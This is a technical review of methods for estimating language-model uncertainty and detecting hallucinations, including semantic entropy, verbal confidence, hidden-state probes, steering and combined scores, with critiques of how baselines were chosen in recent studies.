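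They argue that a model is likely to be hallucinating when its answers vary but its language is assertive. Adding a measure of hedging to semantic entropy raised the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.71 to 0.76 on PopQA, a set of factual questions about named people and things, but only from 0.792 to 0.797 on TriviaQA.

Refusals complicate both findings. Ten versions of "I don't know" have the same meaning, so their semantic entropy is zero although hedging is at its maximum. Llama-3.1-8B refused 43% of the PopQA questions, where the correlation was 0.05, and 5% of the TriviaQA questions, where it was 0.59. Ji and colleagues recognise the zero entropy of refusals as an artefact. They also count refusals as non-hallucinated, so strong hedging predicts the absence of hallucination partly by definition. This may be why the gain was larger on PopQA.

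A better test would leave out the refusals and check the direction of each signal's effect. If mismatch is the problem, the more assertive answers should be wrong more often than hedged answers with the same semantic entropy. If the hedged answers are wrong more often, hedging is just another sign of uncertainty, though it may still improve prediction.

### Reasoning before stating a confidence

A single response can also explore several answers if the model reasons before committing to one. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested whether this improves verbal confidence. They gave 270 questions, mostly factual or mathematical, to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They cut off the reasoning at a chosen length or added the word "Wait" to make it continue, then had the model give an answer and its confidence as a percentage.

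Verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 without reasoning, 0.80 with 500 tokens of reasoning, and about 0.88 with longer reasoning, the same as semantic entropy computed from ten answers without reasoning. On the factual questions, accuracy barely changed with about 200 tokens of reasoning, from 51% to 53%, but the AUROC of verbal confidence rose from 0.66 to 0.84. The improvement in verbal confidence therefore didn't depend on the answers getting better.

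Podolak and Verma's explanation is that the model can't access its uncertainty directly, so it samples from its distribution of possible answers by reasoning, and the percentage summarises the alternatives that come up. To support this, they had GPT-4o-mini read only the reasoning and estimate which answer would follow. The entropy of its estimates had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.85 for DeepSeek's own confidence.

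This shows that the reasoning text contains enough information to predict errors about as well as the stated confidence does, but not that the stated confidence comes from that text. The reader's score and DeepSeek's stated confidence correlated at only 0.57, so they may predict errors well on different questions. A nested regression would show whether the stated confidence adds anything to the reader's score. The prompt also included an instruction to keep re-evaluating confidence while reasoning. In one published example, the reasoning includes "My confidence is high", which could help a reader even if the text mentioned no alternatives.

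Reasoning also differs from repeated sampling because each step depends on the steps before it, and the model may recall a fact that rules out an earlier idea, whereas each sample starts afresh. Verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions without any reasoning, so the claim that the model has no usable uncertainty information before reasoning is also too strong.

Podolak and Verma also compared semantic entropy with verbal confidence at about the same number of generated tokens. Semantic entropy had the higher AUROC, with 0.89 against 0.84 on factual questions and 0.86 against 0.73 on mathematics. However, the two signals were predicting errors in different answers. On mathematics, 25% of the majority answers without reasoning were right, compared with 56% of the answers after reasoning, so the difference in AUROC doesn't reflect only the quality of the signals.

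Editing the reasoning would test the explanation more directly. If the percentage summarises the alternatives in the reasoning, deleting an alternative should raise the percentage and inserting a plausible one should lower it. The explanation also implies that verbal confidence misses the same errors as sampling. When every sample gives the same wrong answer, the reasoning should rarely mention an alternative, and the stated confidence should stay high. Splitting the questions by whether their samples agree would test this.

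### Stability and correctness

Sampling consistency measures how stable a model's answer is when only the random choice of tokens changes. If a question has one right answer and the samples give incompatible answers, at least some of them must be wrong, but agreement among the samples does not guarantee that their answer is right.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, the model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a different one. They exclude consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from training data. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58.

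Answers can also vary without being wrong. The accepted answers to an AmbigQA question about how many jurors sit in a criminal trial include 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. High entropy in a model's answers here reflects the question's ambiguity.

A model that gives the same answer each time it is resampled may still answer differently when the prompt changes. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts, then asked them again with different prompts. Between 3% and 14% of the new answers were wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, first gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate answers. Semantic entropy indicated high certainty in roughly 11% to 31% of the errors they found with realistic prompts.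 More samples from the same prompt would rarely expose these errors, but comparing answers across prompts could. Of the high-certainty errors found on Natural Questions with either of two types of prompt, only 13% to 27% occurred with both, although this was more than chance would produce.

A different model may help catch errors that persist after rewording. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) found that when one model's samples agree, other models disagree with its answer more often if that answer is wrong. This check also fails if all the models have learned the same misconception.

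## Probes and trained heads: what they add to a model's outputs

When a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, its outputs may contain no sign of the error. A probe might still find one in the hidden states, which contain everything that goes into the outputs and possibly more. The amount of this information a probe can extract depends on how many answers labeled correct or incorrect it has to learn from, so even a probe that predicts errors well may add nothing beyond what the outputs already provide.

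### A fair baseline

A probe has an advantage over raw token probability because it has learned from marked answers which patterns go with errors. Some of those patterns have nothing to do with the model's uncertainty. Suppose a test has 100 history questions, of which the model gets 80 right, and 100 chemistry questions, of which it gets 40 right, and that token probability doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones in either subject. The subject is easy to read from the hidden states. A probe that outputs 0.8 for history and 0.4 for chemistry has an AUROC of 0.71, but anyone could do as well using only the questions and the same marked answers.

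The baseline should therefore be trained on the same answers as the probe and include everything that can be observed from outside the model: the text of the question and answer, the answer's length, its token probabilities, the stated confidence and, where the budget allows, the agreement among samples. We then run the nested regressions described earlier, with and without the score of a probe fitted to other questions.

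A joint regression can almost ignore the output features if they are compressed together with far more hidden-state values, and this is easy to miss. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used 24,576 hidden-state values per answer and a handful of output features. Earlier versions of the analysis compressed them all together with principal component analysis, which replaces many columns with the few combinations that vary most. In one dataset, the output features kept about 0.01% of the weight. The "combined" score was therefore nearly the same as the probe's score alone, and the apparent gain was just the difference between the two signals' separate AUROCs. Two signals with equal AUROCs would have shown no gain even if they caught different errors. Kirin later compressed only the hidden states and added the output features afterwards.

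The text the probe covers also matters. In one of Kirin's tests, the text ended just before the final-answer line. In a set of 510 logic questions, 56% of the usable responses had already stated the correct conclusion by then. A probe on such text may be checking a finished answer instead of predicting one. That can be useful, but the baseline must then also be given the finished answer.

### How much of stated confidence the hidden states explain

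Some of the strongest evidence that hidden states add something concerns verbal confidence, not correctness. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions and then received each question and answer again in a new prompt. A line break separated the answer from the instructions for rating it. A language model processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at the line break can't depend on those instructions. It could still depend on the prompt's opening sentence, which introduces an answer that the model gave earlier and might hint at an evaluation.

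The baseline used six summaries of the answer's token log-probabilities: the mean, minimum, maximum, variance, first-token value and last-token value. Across 3,000 questions, the six together explained 10% of the variance in the ratings, no more than the minimum did alone. Adding the hidden state at the line break raised R² by 0.38 at the best layer.

The paper's main text describes 38% as the share of variance the hidden state explains, but the formula in its methods section defines it as the gain over the six summaries, so the hidden state and the summaries together explain about 48%. Another analysis in the same paper gives an R² of about 0.75 for the hidden state alone. The paper doesn't reconcile these figures, but the fixed penalty discussed earlier probably explains much of the difference. That penalty, 1.0, was weak for several thousand columns and about 2,400 training answers. The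 other analysis used a penalty chosen by its performance, although for a different position in the prompt. If 0.75 is the better estimate of the total, 0.38 is an underestimate, and the hidden state adds at least 0.65 in R² beyond the log-probabilities.

Both totals are higher than the 40% of variance that an earlier rating of the same answer explains. But that rating is itself noisy, so the comparison doesn't show that the hidden state measures the model's confidence better than asking again. With the reliability of 0.63 estimated earlier, a noiseless measure of what the two ratings share would explain 63% of the variance.

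An R² of 0.75 is above even that limit, so the hidden state must also predict some of the variation specific to one run. It can do so because it comes from the same prompt as the rating, while the earlier rating came from a different prompt. The log-probabilities also came from that earlier run, so they have the same disadvantage. A fairer test would add the repeat rating and the text of the question and answer to the baseline, since a reader might guess from the text which answers the model would rate low.

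The hidden state accounts for variance in the rating that token probability doesn't, but the rating still predicts correctness less well than token probability does. The rating had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the mean log-probability.

### A state that predicts both signals

In their abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues tested the same model on four-option questions. They predicted each confidence signal from the hidden state just before the answer, from the other signal, and from both together. The second column below and the gains come from the paper, and the first column is calculated from them.

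| Signal to predict | R² from the other signal | R² from the hidden state | Gain from adding the hidden state to the other signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | about 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Token probability | about 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.45 |

Adding the other signal to the hidden state raised R² by less than 0.003 in both cases. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that each signal reflects part of a richer internal state.

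The gain of 0.27 for verbal confidence is more informative than the gain for token probability, because the confidence rating came from a separate prompt. The model calculates its option probabilities from this state after the last layer, so the state must contain what determines token probability. The R² for token probability accordingly rises to 0.74 at the last layer, staying below 1 because a linear fit can't fully reproduce the conversion into probabilities.

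It also looks inconsistent with *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, where the state just before the answer explained only about 20% of the variance in ratings and the state after the answer explained far more. The question format may account for the difference. A model given four options has processed every possible answer before it chooses one, whereas a model given an open question has no answer to evaluate until it has written one. Kumaran and colleagues found that the state at the end of the question, before the options, predicted neither signal, which fits this explanation.

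The probe gave no evidence that the hidden state holds more information about correctness than the output does. When trained to predict whether the answer was right, it had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for token probability. The state must contain at least as much information about correctness as token probability does, because the model calculates token probability from it. With about 2,000 marked answers and thousands of dimensions, the probe probably missed some of this information, so 0.59 is a lower limit on what the state contains.

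Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether hidden states help predict abstention. They removed what the two confidence signals explained from the correctness probe's score, and the remainder predicted later abstention only at about chance (AUROC 0.51). This gives no evidence that the model's decisions draw on extra knowledge about correctness, though the probe was weak and could have missed it. When they trained a probe on abstention itself, using the same hidden states, its AUROC was 0.77 after controlling for both confidence signals and 0.75 after also controlling for the probabilities of all four options. The hidden states thus add a lot to the outputs for predicting abstention, even though they add nothing measurable for predicting correctness.

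### Do probes predict correctness better than the outputs?

Probes are commonly accurate, but often at predicting a different outcome. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems with an earlier step already filled in. The filled-in result was wrong in half of the matched cases. A probe separated contexts containing a wrong result from those containing the correct one with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all five models and settings tested, while no measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.70.

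The comparison favours the probe because the probe was trained on labelled examples, while each of the other measures was a single unfitted number. More importantly, the wrong result was visible in the prompt, so a program that redid the arithmetic would have found it without using hidden states. The probe seems to track more than one kind of surface error. When trained on four types of mistake, it detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91. This shows that the model's states reflect the inconsistency, but it doesn't show that the probe adds to what an outside reader could find.

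The same probe did about as well as chance at predicting which wrong contexts would lead to a failure, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53. Goel and colleagues call this a gap between what the model has encoded and what it expresses. The result is weaker than it sounds because they count a failure only when the model gets the problem wrong with the corrupted step and right with the clean one. Problems it gets wrong either way count as non-failures.

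The reported percentages for Qwen3-4B without extended reasoning correspond to 86 problems. The model solved 25 with the clean step and 24 with the corrupted one, so it got 62 wrong with the corrupted step, and at least 37 of those count as non-failures. With at most 25 failures, the 95% margin around an AUROC of 0.50 is also at least 0.13 either way. The probe had learned to recognise corruption, but every problem in this test was corrupted, so a probe trained on the final answers might have done better.

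Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained probes directly on correctness, using the hidden state before the model had generated anything. The baselines were four classifiers that used only the question: its words, its length and similar features, its subject, and its expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's accuracy on a new set of 784 questions was 2.4 percentage points above the best baseline. On the obscure questions, it was 2.5 points below. Margins of a point or two are expected by chance, because the probe's figure is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's is the best of four classifiers.

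On PopQA, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the best baseline by 25 points, compared with 4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 6 for the larger Qwen3-4B. Most of Llama's margin remained when Kazei dropped refusals from the evaluation. When applied to a different question set without refitting, the probe kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. Kazei suggests that training explains the difference between the models, because Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly. That is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways.

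Llama's 25 points are the best sign here that a probe can pick up information about correctness that isn't in the question. But none of the baselines included Llama's token probabilities, samples or stated confidence, so the result doesn't show that the probe adds anything to the output. The text baselines were also simple, and a stronger one could recognise, for example, that a question is about an obscure person even if the name wasn't in the training questions.

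### What remains after difficulty and text

Kirin's study shows how much these missing baselines can matter. It used Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs each token through the same 48 layers four times. The model answered synthetic logic questions, and the probe used its hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in responses that had not stated an answer by that point.

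On the first set of questions, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.52 for token probability. But two facts about the question, the length of its prompt and the number of steps in its proof, reached 0.69 by themselves. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and added six such facts to the baseline:

| Predictors | AUROC across questions | Right answer scored above wrong one, same question |
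|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.68 | 52% |
| Hidden states | 0.68 | 74% |
| Both | 0.73 | 69% |

Across questions, the hidden states added 0.053 to the baseline, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Without the question features, the apparent gain had been 0.153, although part of the difference comes from a correction to how the features were combined. The result also depended on how the questions were divided, with the interval excluding zero in 16 of the 31 divisions tried.

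The probe did much better than the baseline at comparing answers to the same question, so question difficulty can't fully explain its performance. It scored 74% on only 73 pairs, with an interval from 64% to 83%, but still scored 71% when Kirin used all 237 available pairs.

The probe's within-question signal seems to come from signs that the model was about to answer too early. In 78% of the pairs, the wrong answer came sooner than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. The text contained these signs too. From the same 48 tokens, a classifier based on word counts ranked 75% of the held-out pairs correctly, and a fine-tuned language model ranked 72%. The probe on the hidden states did better than token probability here, but no better than the models trained on the text.

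The effect may also be specific to these questions. The probe ranked only 53% of same-question pairs correctly on GSM8K, and 57% on the logic questions with a related version of Ouro. Both intervals include 50%, the rate expected by chance.

Kirin also tested the early probe against a baseline that now included the length, token probabilities and entropy of each finished answer, its agreement with the other samples, and the question features. Adding the probe to this baseline made no measurable difference to decisions about which answers to withhold. But among answers that all the other usable samples agreed with, the probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.69.

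Sampling consistency can't flag a wrong answer when all the samples agree, so a signal that could would be valuable. However, only 36 of the 1,855 unanimous answers were wrong, so catching them would improve overall results only slightly. The AUROC also compares answers to different questions, so it may reflect question difficulty. The most useful test of a probe would use a dataset where unanimous wrong answers are common and a baseline that includes question features and a trained text reader.

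A probe can be worth using even if it adds no information to the full set of outputs, because its score can be available earlier. Kirin's probe gave its score after 48 tokens, while measuring agreement required four finished responses. A program that has to decide early whether to continue can't use agreement, so the fair baseline for the probe is whatever can be read from the text by that point.

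### Information that a probe can decode but the model may not use

A successful probe shows that someone with labelled examples can predict a property from the hidden states, but the model may never use that information for the behaviour we care about. The information might be a by-product of another calculation, or the probe might rely on something that only correlates with what the model uses.

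*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports that probes could predict the model's confidence rating from the hidden state at the line break after the answer and from the state at the next token. To test which state affected the rating, the experimenters steered the model with the average difference between the 25 answers with the highest ratings and the 25 with the lowest, all of them correct. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the ratings markedly, while steering at the next token had no effect.

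Other interventions supported the same conclusion. When the experimenters replaced the answer's tokens with an uninformative average, high ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring only the original state at the line break recovered about 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. Giving a highly rated answer the line-break state from a poorly rated one lowered its rating more than giving it the state from another highly rated answer.

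Together these tests are good evidence that the rating draws on the state at the line break, but they don't show what that state represents. The state would pass all of them whether it recorded how familiar the answer looked or an evaluation of whether the answer fits the question. The paper favors the second interpretation because the state explains more than six summaries of log-probability do, but familiarity could also explain more than those summaries.

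A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because removing one copy of the information has no effect if another remains, even if the model normally uses both. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, restoring the state at the line break again recovered confidence, but replacing that state with an average in an otherwise normal run had no effect. The same information was available near the end of the reasoning text, so the model could presumably get it from there.

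### What steering can and cannot show

We can learn little from the size of a steering effect unless we know what the vector was built from. Kumaran and colleagues showed that steering Gemma 3 27B with a confidence vector can control how often it abstains. Its abstention rate fell from 66.5% at the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence, while accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59% to 54%.

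But they built the vector from questions that differed in the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so it already contained readiness to abstain. They attribute about two thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence, but they measure that shift partly by the probability of the abstention option. A model that always chooses the most probable option abstains exactly when abstention is the most probable, so the measure is close to the decision itself. A better test would use a vector built from answers that differ in confidence before any option to abstain appears.

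Steering can also change something more superficial than intended. Kazei found a direction that separated upcoming refusals from wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B. Adding it at 0.9 times the average size of the hidden state made the model open with a refusal phrase, such as "As of", on 97% of 30 questions that it had answered wrongly. But only 30% of the responses were refusals in the end, because the model often went on to answer anyway. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing the hidden states, produced refusals about as often. The direction therefore seems to control little beyond the opening words.

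Attempts to steer models towards correctness have mostly failed. Kazei found that pushing either way along the correctness direction had about the same effect, with a few changes on borderline questions. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction, three of which required training small added modules, and none consistently raised the success rate. Some of these tests were very small, including one with 12 new tasks.

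These failures don't prove that models don't use information about correctness. As Kazei points out, a model can always produce a refusal, but it can produce the right answer only if it has the fact. A signal that an answer is probably wrong doesn't supply a better one. The model might still use that signal to lower its stated confidence or add a warning, so it would make more sense to steer along the correctness direction and measure whether the model does either.

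### Separate directions and separate scores

Researchers often compare two probes by the angle between their weight vectors, as Kumaran did with the probes for correctness and abstention. But the angle doesn't determine how much the probes' scores overlap. For probes with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the correlation between the scores is

$$r = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2}}$$

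where Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances of the hidden-state dimensions. Suppose a hidden state has two dimensions with equal variance that correlate at 0.80. One probe uses only the first dimension, and the other uses only the second. Their weight vectors are at right angles, but their scores correlate at 0.80. In a regression, most of what they explain would probably be shared.

Directions that look different may also have the same effect. Kazei derived refusal directions in several ways, and some that were 81° apart had the same effect on the model's opening words. A direction that predicts well may also steer poorly. Another probe, fitted to the hidden states before their final rescaling, separated refusals from wrong answers as accurately as the main probe but had half the effect when used for steering.

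The angle, the correlation, and each score's unique variance are therefore all worth reporting. Only the correlation and the unique variance show whether someone who already has one probe's score would gain from the other. Showing that the model *uses* two separate representations requires changing one and checking that the other's effects stay the same.

### What a trained head learns depends on its target

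A probe or head learns whatever its training labels reward. With the usual training objectives and enough data, its output approaches the average value of the target among answers with the same inputs:

$$f(h) \approx \mathbb{E}[\,\text{target} \mid h\,]$$

Two heads with identical inputs can therefore produce very different signals. In an invented example, a model's hidden states allow a head to sort 200 answers into three groups:

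| Group | Answers | Right | Agreement among samples | Output of a head trained on agreement | Output of a head trained on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts | 100 | 95 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Misconceptions | 40 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Guesses | 60 | 24 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

The head trained on agreement predicts agreement perfectly, but its AUROC for correctness is only 0.64, because it can't separate misconceptions from known facts. The head trained on correctness has an AUROC of 0.89, but explains only 16% of the variance in agreement. Both heads used all the useful information in the hidden states, but testing each head only on the other's target would suggest that there was little.

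Like the probes in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, the first head estimates what sampling would measure, so it misses the same errors that sampling misses. It may still appear to add information to an agreement score based on ten samples, because training on many similar questions averages out some of the sampling noise.

The same limit applies to a model that learns to state its sampling consistency as its confidence. If the training succeeds completely, the stated number matches the agreement rate and takes only a few tokens to produce. In the table, the model would report 100% for its misconceptions. An evaluation should therefore measure separately how well the reports track agreement and how well they track correctness, since the first can improve a lot while the second barely changes.

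Training on correctness avoids this limit but makes the head's score harder to interpret. From the marked answers, the head learns which groups contain mostly wrong answers, and this information may be absent from the model itself. In the table, the hidden states need only distinguish the subjects that attract misconceptions for the head to learn this. The score can therefore be excellent for catching errors without being evidence that the model represented its answer as wrong. It may also fail on new subjects, where the link between subject and error no longer holds. Testing the head on subjects left out of training shows how much of its performance depends on that link.

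### Small changes in the target

A seemingly minor change to the labels can change how much a probe appears to add to the visible text. Kirin's model often continued writing after giving an answer, and sometimes gave another. With labels based on the last answer, a fine-tuned language model that read the first 48 tokens predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.77, about the same as the probe. With labels based on the first answer, the fine-tuned model's AUROC fell to 0.52, while the probe's rose slightly to 0.78. Depending on which labels they had, a researcher could have concluded that the visible text was as good as the hidden states or that it was nearly useless.

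Whether a probe is trained to detect good answers or correct ones can matter just as much. Kirin trained other probes to rank finished answers from public datasets by quality, and they did much better than chance. When Kirin used them to find the correct answers among the model's own samples, their AUROCs were 0.35 to 0.48, below the chance level of 0.5. The test covered only 16 questions, but it gives no reason to expect a probe trained for one target to work for the other.

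Some targets also limit what a head can add, however well it learns. The P(IK) head of Kadavath and colleagues, for example, scores only the question. If a model gets half of the questions right 90% of the time and the other half right 10% of the time, the total variance in correctness is 0.25. It splits into a part between questions and a part within them:

$$0.25 = \underbrace{0.16}_{\text{between questions}} + \underbrace{0.09}_{\text{within questions}}$$

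A perfect P(IK) head explains 0.16/0.25 = 64% of the variance. Only a signal that differs between answers to the same question can explain any of the other 36%.

### Giving a head the right comparison

Trained heads need stricter baselines than probes because they often have more inputs and sometimes change the model. If the inputs include token-probability statistics, as with the claim-level heads described earlier, part of the score is token-probability confidence refitted to the task. The fair baseline is a second head with the same architecture and training answers that takes only those statistics as inputs. The difference in performance between the two heads measures what the other inputs add.

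When training also changes the model, as it did for P(IK), a good score doesn't show that the original model's hidden states contained the information in an accessible form, because fine-tuning may have created it. Testing the original model requires keeping it frozen. If the aim is only to build the best error detector, fine-tuning is fine, but the baseline should include the fine-tuned model's outputs, because the same training might also have improved its token probabilities or stated confidence.

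A useful experiment would train four heads on the same frozen states and questions, changing only the target: the correctness of one answer, the success rate over many answers, the agreement among samples, or the model's stated confidence. Using each head to predict all four outcomes would give 16 results. If the correctness head adds information to the other three heads and to the text and output signals, the hidden states support a separate signal of correctness. If it adds nothing once the agreement head is in the regression, the two heads have mostly learned the same thing.

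## Combining signals: when the joint score is better and when it misleads

In principle, a signal that adds information to the others should improve a score that combines them all. The size of the improvement depends on how well each signal works alone and how strongly the signals correlate. For two normally distributed signals, we can calculate the improvement in advance.

### The expected gain

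We first scale each signal so that its standard deviation is 1 among right answers and also among wrong ones. The signal's separation *d* is then its mean for right answers minus its mean for wrong ones. If we pick one answer of each kind at random, the difference between their scores has a mean of *d* and a variance of 2. The right answer therefore scores higher with probability

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

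where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve up to that point. A separation of 0.8 gives an AUROC of 0.71.

Now suppose that two signals have separations $d_1$ and $d_2$, and that they correlate at ρ among right answers and equally among wrong ones. A score that weights them by $w_1$ and $w_2$ has a separation of

$$d = \frac{w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2\rho\, w_1 w_2}}$$

This is largest when $w_1$ is proportional to $d_1 - \rho d_2$ and $w_2$ to $d_2 - \rho d_1$, which gives

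$$d^2 = \frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2\rho\, d_1 d_2}{1-\rho^2}$$

For two signals that both have a separation of 0.8, and so an AUROC of 0.71 alone, the best combined score does as follows:

| Correlation within each class | AUROC of the best combined score |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 |

The correlation ρ in this table and in the formula is computed separately for right and wrong answers. An ordinary correlation matrix pools them. Two useful signals are both higher for right answers, so they correlate across the whole dataset even if they are unrelated within each class. In the row for zero, with half the answers right, the ordinary correlation would be 0.14.

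Equal weights are best when the two signals are equally good, but they can do harm when one is much weaker. Suppose the separations are 1.0 and 0.2 and the signals correlate at 0.5. The stronger signal alone has an AUROC of 0.76, and averaging it with the weaker one lowers that to 0.69. The best rule gives the weaker signal a negative weight, a third the size of the stronger one's, and reaches 0.77. This is another case of suppression, but it improves AUROC by only about 0.01 over the stronger signal alone. Equal weighting scores 0.08 below the best rule.

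An equal-weight average beats the stronger signal only if

$$\frac{d_2}{d_1} > \sqrt{2(1+\rho)} - 1$$

If the stronger signal has an AUROC of 0.76, an equal-weight average of the two standardized signals beats it only when the weaker signal's AUROC is above 0.62 at a correlation of zero, 0.70 at a correlation of 0.5, and 0.75 at a correlation of 0.9.

### Averages with fixed weights

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest combination, a plain average of verbal confidence and sampling consistency, on three open reasoning models and 17 tasks. They drew several full reasoning runs per question, each ending in an answer and a stated confidence. To get verbal confidence, they averaged the stated confidence of the runs that gave the majority answer.

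In mathematics, the AUROC was 0.713 for a single report and 0.842 for the combined score from two runs. The combined score uses an extra run as well as an extra signal, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. The table also shows each signal computed from the same two runs. The last two columns, calculated from the task-level results, compare the combined score with whichever signal was better on each task.

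| Tasks | One report | Verbal, two runs | Consistency, two runs | Combined, two runs | Mean gain over the better signal, two runs | Same, eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.706 | 0.842 | 0.057 | 0.043 |
| Other science and technical subjects | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.666 | 0.802 | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.633 | 0.749 | 0.040 | 0.033 |

Less than half of the 0.129 rise in mathematics is a gain over the better signal at the same compute. Much of the rest comes from AIME, a competition set with only 60 problems that makes up a third of the mathematics average. On AIME, consistency had an AUROC of 0.826 with two runs and verbal confidence only 0.672, so the average for verbal confidence is easy to beat. Still, the combined score beat the better signal on all 17 tasks, which is strong evidence that the two signals complement each other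 in these models.

Del and colleagues also report that the combined score from two runs beats either signal alone from eight runs. This holds on average, but in mathematics the combined score led only narrowly on the two larger tasks (0.855 against 0.849, and 0.777 against 0.775), and on AIME the consistency of eight runs did slightly better.

Any mixture that included both signals had nearly the same AUROC, whatever the weight. This is probably because, with two runs, consistency can only be 1 (if the runs agree) or 0.5 (if they don't). If all the stated confidences lie between 0.8 and 1, any weight on consistency above 0.29 and below 1 ranks every answer on which the runs agree above every answer on which they don't, and verbal confidence only sorts the answers within those two groups. Changing the weight within that range doesn't change the ranking.

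The bell-curve formula also fails for coarse signals like this one. On GSM8K, verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.719 and consistency 0.633. The formula predicts a combined AUROC of 0.75 if the signals are uncorrelated within each class, but the combined score reached 0.777. Suppose the two runs disagree for 3% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Consistency then has an AUROC of 0.635, because most pairs tie. If verbal confidence breaks those ties as well as it ranks answers in general, the combined score reaches 0.79. A signal that doesn't distinguish between most answers but is reliable on the rest adds more to a combination than its own AUROC suggests.

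Kendall's τ between verbal confidence and consistency rose steadily with more runs. It was lowest in mathematics, and combining the two signals helped most where τ was low. Del and colleagues conclude that the signals hold different information with few runs and converge as runs are added. Noise could explain at least part of this more simply. Two runs give a very rough estimate of how consistent a model is, so the correlation should rise with more runs even if the underlying quantities are no more alike.

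*SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) combines two signals from a single reasoning run. The first is the number of hedging phrases, such as "maybe", divided by one plus the number of checking phrases, such as "let me check". The second is verbal confidence. The method standardises both signals and adds them with equal weights. Across seven models and three multiple-choice sets, the sum had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.751 for the ratio and 0.745 for verbal confidence.

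The sum beat the better of its two parts in 13 of the 21 individual results, tied in one and lost in seven, and its average margin over the better part was only 0.009. Most of the apparent gain of 0.04 arises because the better part differs from case to case. The sum is still useful, because someone without marked answers can't tell in advance which part will do better, and using the sum protects against choosing the wrong one.

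Pandey and colleagues found that the sum did worse than the stronger signal alone when the other signal was weak, as the formula predicts. For Qwen3 4B on MMLU-Pro, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.802 and verbal confidence had 0.639. At those values, an equal-weight sum would barely match the ratio alone even if the signals were uncorrelated. The sum scored 0.768, which the formula gives for a within-class correlation of about 0.35.

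The least favourable results come from *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026). The models are given a screenshot and an instruction and choose where to click, and a click is correct if it lands on the target. For four open models on four datasets, the researchers averaged four pairs of standardised scores, such as a probe with sampling consistency. The averages won in 19 of 64 cases. For three commercial models, which had fewer scores available, averages of three such pairs won in 10 of 36 cases.

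However, an average counted as a success only if it beat the best single method in the whole panel, which had 27 methods for the open models and 8 for the commercial ones. For the model POINTS-GUI on ScreenSpot-V2, one pair combined the effect of rewording the instruction (AUROC 0.57) with the effect of altering the image (AUROC 0.60). If uncorrelated, they could reach about 0.62 together. The best method in the panel, a probe, had 0.84, so the average could have comfortably beaten both of its parts and still counted as a failure.

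### Weights learned from marked answers

Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection*, fitted the weights for combining scores instead of fixing them. They used four commercial models and nine datasets of short answers, long texts and program code, with up to 17 scores for each short answer. They tried logistic regression, a weighted average and two methods based on decision trees. The best of the four beat the best single score in 30 of 32 settings. On short answers, the median gain in AUROC was 0.034.

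Both sides of that comparison were chosen with hindsight. Chauhan and colleagues point out that they used the test answers to choose the best single score, which makes it a hard baseline to beat. But they also report the best of the four combinations, so the result doesn't show how well a user who had to pick one method beforehand would do. They recommend logistic regression, which was competitive throughout and whose performance often levelled off after 100 to 200 marked answers.

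More informative is what happened when they restricted the inputs for the five short-answer datasets:

| Scores available | Settings in which the best combination won | Median gain in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only scores, from repeated samples and verbal confidence | 19 of 20 | 0.024 |
| Six token-probability scores from one answer | 11 of 20 | 0.002 |
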